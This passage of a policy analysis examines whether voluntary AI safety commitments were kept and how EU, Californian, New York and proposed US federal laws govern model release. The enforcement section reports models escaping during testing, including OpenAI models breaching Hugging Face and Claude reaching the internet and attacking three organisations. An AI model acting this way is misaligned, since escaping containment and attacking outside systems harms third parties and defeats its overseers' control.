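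*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could hold companies to their commitments. Senior people from each company affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two sets of rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording does not always protect a company. US states have almost identical powers and could bring cases if the FTC lost interest.

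This argument works best for promises that are easy to check. If a company falsely said it had hired outside experts to test a model, the FTC could treat that much like a false claim to belong to Privacy Shield. The FTC would find it harder to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research on social risks.

The promise must also matter to consumers. Under the legal test described in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a deceptive statement, omission or practice must be material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Someone might choose a chatbot because its maker promised to test it for safety, but few people choose one for its maker's precautions against theft by employees. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have had little chance to clarify such points.

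The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against any AI developer for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. Its deception cases about AI have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer". An FTC warning about privacy came closer to covering the voluntary commitments. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency told companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". But the warning mainly concerned customers' data, and a pledge to a president is not obviously a commitment to customers.

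A case has probably become less likely since then. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes instructions to review the FTC's past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new policy on deception by AI companies, but it targeted companies that steer their models' answers in ways consumers would not expect. After examining what the major developers had told the public, the International Center for Law & Economics replied that the agency might lack a legal basis even for that policy.

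Section 5 also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a commitment. It prohibits deception, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has deceived few people. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, it published the new policy and its reasons. A company worried about FTC enforcement can also protect itself by making fewer or vaguer promises.

### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

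The most detailed study of compliance comes from Wang and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, who helped propose Stanford's review board. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

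The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The companies had shown little on the promises closest to release, though these averages don't reflect that. The table gives the number of companies for which Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence on each of these promises.

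| Promise | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming of all the risks named in the text | 2 |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cybersecurity for model weights | 5 |
| Giving only staff who need them access to weights | 4 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 2 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights out of the eight commitments. The study reports an average of 17% in its abstract but 23% in its detailed results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is counted as having no public evidence in the lower figure and given full marks in the higher one. Both averages are low for a commitment that companies have commercial reasons to keep.

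The 17% or 23% measures what companies disclosed about guarding their model weights, and the real level of protection may have been much higher. A company got zero if it had published nothing, whatever it did in private, yet the signatories had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Explaining exactly how a company guards its weights may also help a thief. Some signatories barely developed models of their own and had few weights to guard.

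Other parts of the method were generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but companies without models that generate them got full marks automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Every indicator counted equally, so a company gained as much from supporting education as from having outsiders attack its model.

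A high score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, either. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise their models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their practices were already closer to the commitments.

At least eight of the companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments. Wang and colleagues rejected some of these claims. Meta, for example, said it had met the promise to share information on risks by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Meta's reading had some basis, since the commitments ask companies to "work toward" information sharing. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its promises beside the actions it has taken, though they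 did not treat the page as proof that it had kept them.

### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is easier to check in one respect, because it set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing.

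The number of frameworks was still 12 in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. So fewer than half of the signatories had put in writing when they would hold a model back, which was their most important promise about release.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories in February 2025. Ten had not publicly met every part of the commitment, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades are a campaigning group's opinion, but it is a fact that the documents are missing.

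*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks more systematically, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, which had co-signed the joint statement of 2022, came last with 8%. This is a harsh standard for a first attempt, since nuclear power had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing new practices.

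The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than the scores. Many companies say they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, and often leave unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several judge their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although under the Seoul text they are supposed to explain changes.

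This study assessed only written promises, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also assesses conduct, though it does not specifically track the Seoul commitments. It again ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral, although xAI had published a framework.

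The sharpest public dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on an August open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had published the document by then. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

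The lawmakers had a case, since people can hardly use a safety report to judge a release if the report arrives afterward. But Google had one too. The Seoul signatories had promised "public transparency" without a date, and the White House text set no deadline for its reports, so the lawmakers were asking Google for a timeline that neither text contained.

### What the governments added

Governments brought together companies that had never agreed on a shared text about release. The joint statement of 2022 had only three signatories. The White House and Seoul lists included Google, Meta and Stability AI, and the Seoul list also included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The promises were also specific enough, if only barely, for researchers to count who had kept them, whereas the Partnership on AI's recommendations were not specific enough to score for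 compliance.

This breadth was possible partly because neither text addresses the main disagreement, which was over when a developer may publish weights. The Seoul thresholds could in principle rule out an open release, but each company sets its own. Leaving the decision to each company made it easy for supporters of openness to sign, and it carried less risk under competition law than a joint promise to withhold models would have.

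Governments also set up institutes that could test models before release, which was more useful oversight than reading company reports. Four major developers agreed to such tests at a British summit in November 2023, but three had not yet provided access by the following April, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements giving the US institute access to their models. Even with access, an institute could report a danger to the developer but could not stop the release.

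Publicity was the main penalty, and it had some effect. Google had to answer to lawmakers and the press for a late document, which no company had to do over the 2022 joint statement. But Google kept the right to sell the model, and Mistral remained a signatory after missing the Seoul deadline. Neither text provided even for a government to remove companies from the list of signatories.

The Trump administration has since obtained voluntary commitments from a smaller group of companies. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised better internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President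 Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines under a "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could provide the regular outside check that the 2023 and 2024 commitments lacked, but the companies will be hiring them, and the administration has announced no penalty for failing an audit.

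## Laws that bind developers, and how far they reach release

Under the White House and Seoul promises, each company could still release a model after a bad test result and could later rewrite its promise. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws backed by fines. The US federal government also had a reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, until Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

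All four use thresholds of computation, counted in arithmetic operations during training. For scale, GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³.

| Instrument | Duty-holder | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers offering such a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; above the threshold, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk |
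| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each release; report incidents | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | Same duties as closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same duties as closed models |
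| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, protection of weights and red-team results | Department of Commerce | A $10,000 fine or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Same duties, plus a government study |

The four laws require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find, and in Europe to reduce those risks as well. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

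### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". A developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model was on the market before August 2025, the developer has until August 2027 to comply.

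Some models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

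The Act does not specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants. Under its safety chapter, a company sets criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable and goes ahead with a model only if the model meets them. Otherwise, the company must first reduce the risk, which can mean restricting the release or keeping the model off the market.

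This resembles the Seoul promise, because the developer again chooses its own limit. But a company that signs the Code must also send the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the time the model goes on the market. If it sends an interim version by then, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release.

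Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. They must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they comply. Companies that ignored the joint statement of 2022 had no underlying law to comply with.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer therefore makes the first decision about release, and the Commission can reverse it. Reversal works well for a model behind an API, because the developer can switch off access in Europe, but it does not work well for published weights.

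The possible fine is large enough to matter. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

The Act would have had much less effect on the releases of 2020 to 2022. Training even PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Commission guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. GPT-3 and OPT-175B exceed that threshold, but GPT-J and Stable Diffusion fall below it.

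### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its first known inquiry concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated this as the first test of the new rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information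 and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had issued no fine or formal finding.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered the incidents when the inquiry became public. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give this view some support by calling on developers to evaluate risky models before first putting them on the market. But a duty to evaluate a model before sale does not obviously require developers to contain it during every experiment.

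Neither case concerns a decision to release a model. If the Commission wins, it will have established some control over what happens inside a laboratory, but its power to take a model off the market will remain untested.

### California and New York

California nearly enacted a law that governed release directly. SB 1047, which the legislature approved in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

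He signed SB 53 a year later, in September 2025. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) summarises it as requiring large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, including how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases a new model.

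California's law makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework. The state does not have to prove that the broken promise mattered to consumers, as the Federal Trade Commission would when enforcing a voluntary promise. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

The developer still writes the framework. It can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking SB 53.

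Vague wording can also make a framework hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since.

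SB 53 treats open and closed models alike. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts. Under the law's version of the marginal-risk test, a developer can disregard the risk from information a model provides if people can find much the same information from sources other than foundation models. Excluding other models prevents risk from building up over many releases that each add a little.

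New York's law changed in a similar way. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and replaced most of the text with rules modelled on California's.

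Lawmakers in both states had approved a rule on release, but both governors would accept only rules centred on disclosure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

The state laws' definitions of a reportable incident also leave gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, notes that several kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that broke out of a test and entered another company's computers might not qualify if it caused no such harm, although the state laws do cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

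### How Executive Order 14110 lapsed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

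This reporting obligation carried a legal penalty and went further than the White House promises of three months earlier. But it did not restrict release, so a developer could have reported an alarming test result and published the weights the next day.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finalized it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. He did not need a vote in Congress and gave companies no notice. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as the end of "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

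The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. It did fairly well on the four tests of a binding norm, since it was clear who had to comply, a department checked them, there was a penalty, and companies could not easily opt out. Its weakness was that one person could end it. A law like SB 53 is more durable because a new governor cannot repeal it alone.

Trump's own Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review scheme of June 2026, is as easy to revoke and less demanding. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) still describes it as a sharp change for an administration that had opposed such oversight.

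### The NTIA's answer on open weights

Executive Order 14110 also led to the US government's most careful response to the open-science objection. The order asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA received more than 300 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

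The NTIA considered restricting open weights and promoting them without reservation, but chose to monitor the risks and act if the evidence changed. It concluded that the available evidence did not justify restricting the open models of the time, but was also not enough to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, compare it with thresholds for concern, and restrict access to a model's weights if the risk became high enough.

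Like Kapoor and colleagues, the NTIA considered marginal risk. It also considered the benefits, including enabling the safety research that EleutherAI had stressed and giving smaller companies an alternative to the largest developers.

This was a reasonable position for anyone who thought restrictions premature, and it left open the option of imposing them later. But it depended on the government doing the monitoring, and on someone setting a threshold and having legal authority to act when a model crossed it. The report did not create that authority. The government would also have needed to act on warning signs from closed models before anyone published an open equivalent, and the report could not ensure that.

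The next administration continued to support openness and put less weight on possible restrictions. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones.

### Federal pre-emption

The main threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against the growing variety of state AI laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

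The nearest thing to a federal replacement was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could override all three.

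Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. His worry is fair if the federal rules are weaker than the state laws they replace or take longer to start, since developers could for a time have fewer duties than before.

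Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted that this took only seven weeks. The July bill would have pre-empted less state law than the draft. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left the states in charge of how people use AI. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

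As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters).

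### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

By December three proposals were leading, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift" in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

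Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the revision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's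 models gained capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three overall, but the MONITOR Act makes the clearest break with existing law on release. Under SB 53, a developer decides by itself whether to release a model. If the government can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless an official intervenes in time. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so delay or indecision at the agency would hold the model back.

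That difference matters most for open weights, because an order to withdraw them comes too late. But a licensing agency can also do more damage. If it is understaffed, it will hold up harmless models, including open ones whose developers cannot wait long, whereas an understaffed agency with the power to block releases will miss some dangerous models.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, companies already treat the government's review as close to a requirement, whatever Executive Order 14409 says. But a company now has more legal room to release a model against the government's wishes than it would under a licensing law.

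None of the proposals is close to passage. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so they would not start until July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

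### The laws and the obstacles of 2020–2022

Legislatures have, at least formally, supplied the enforcer that the voluntary norms lacked. Europe's AI Office and California's attorney general can act without a developer's consent. The size of the penalty still matters. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost a company $50 million. A $1 million fine would not persuade it to wait, even if it were certain to be caught. A one-in-ten chance of a €600 million fine might, because the expected cost is €60 million.

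The laws also impose the same duties on competing companies, which no lab could do to its rivals. A developer that publishes its test results in California knows that other large developers must publish theirs. This could build the trust that an assurance game requires. But the duties are the same mainly on paper, because SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A cautious company can still fall behind a rival with a looser framework.

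Some rivals also fall outside the rules. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Yet V3 was among the best open models when it was released. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold unless regulators lower it or designate the models individually. Regulators would find it harder still to enforce a fine against a foreign developer with no local office.

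Felstead argued that competition law is much less of an obstacle to a statute, because a statute does not require developers to agree anything with their rivals. Existing laws do not allow developers to arrange a joint delay, however, so some of them still want an antitrust exemption. If the SAFE AI Act let the government limit the growth of capabilities, companies would have less need for an agreement to delay.

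Europe exempts most open models from some documentation requirements but treats the most powerful ones like closed models, while California treats open and closed models alike. Neither bans open weights, which makes the rules acceptable to many supporters of openness. It also means that a developer can comply with all its duties and still publish a model that no one can withdraw. A European developer that judged its model's risks acceptable would not have to wait for the AI Office to read its report before publishing.

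Elected lawmakers also have a better claim to set rules for everyone than Stanford or three API companies had. The European Code went through a public drafting process, and the American bills are open to amendment. Secrecy can weaken that claim. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not judge whether the tests were strict or whether the companies had shaped them. Passing a law does not end such suspicion, as the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic's proposals showed.

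### Whether lawmakers learned from the voluntary norms

These laws include much of what was in the earlier proposals. They require developers to consider misuse before release, document their models' weaknesses and share what they learn. The record only partly supports the idea that lawmakers saw the voluntary norms fail and replaced them.

The best evidence is in the findings of SB 53, where California's legislature judged that a voluntary norm had fallen short. It wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and it concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. But the legislature was judging the publication of safety frameworks, which spread after 2023, not the release norms of 2020 to 2022.

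Rishi Bommasani, who helped propose Stanford's review board in 2022, later helped to shape a binding law, SB 53. He was a lead writer on the June 2025 frontier AI policy report from the group of experts Newsom relied on after vetoing SB 1047. The report, which influenced SB 53, recommended transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, and drew on measurements by Bommasani's centre of how little developers disclosed. However, the law has no review board and gives researchers no right of access to models.

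Europe's decision to legislate came too early to be a response to the failure of these norms. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month before the Partnership on AI published its recommendations. The Commission had considered a voluntary labelling scheme but chose binding rules for risky uses instead. The duties for general-purpose models were added later, during negotiations. The Act's recitals justify these duties mainly on the grounds that many other products depend on the models and that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm.

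American politicians have more often cited social media. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the past decade had shown what happens when Congress leaves technology companies "to regulate themselves". His examples were social media and foreign interference online, and he wanted independent monitoring to be compulsory for every company. Senator Richard Blumenthal made the same comparison in May 2023, when he opened a hearing at which Sam Altman testified. Both senators based their arguments on the failure of self-regulation in a different industry.

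CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite Washington's earlier opposition to state rules. Such frameworks were already common among leading developers, so lawmakers could require them without making most of those companies change much. Lawmakers had no comparable practice to build on for a rule about when to withhold a model. None of the enacted laws appears to cite the Partnership's paper, Stanford's review board or the companies' joint statement.
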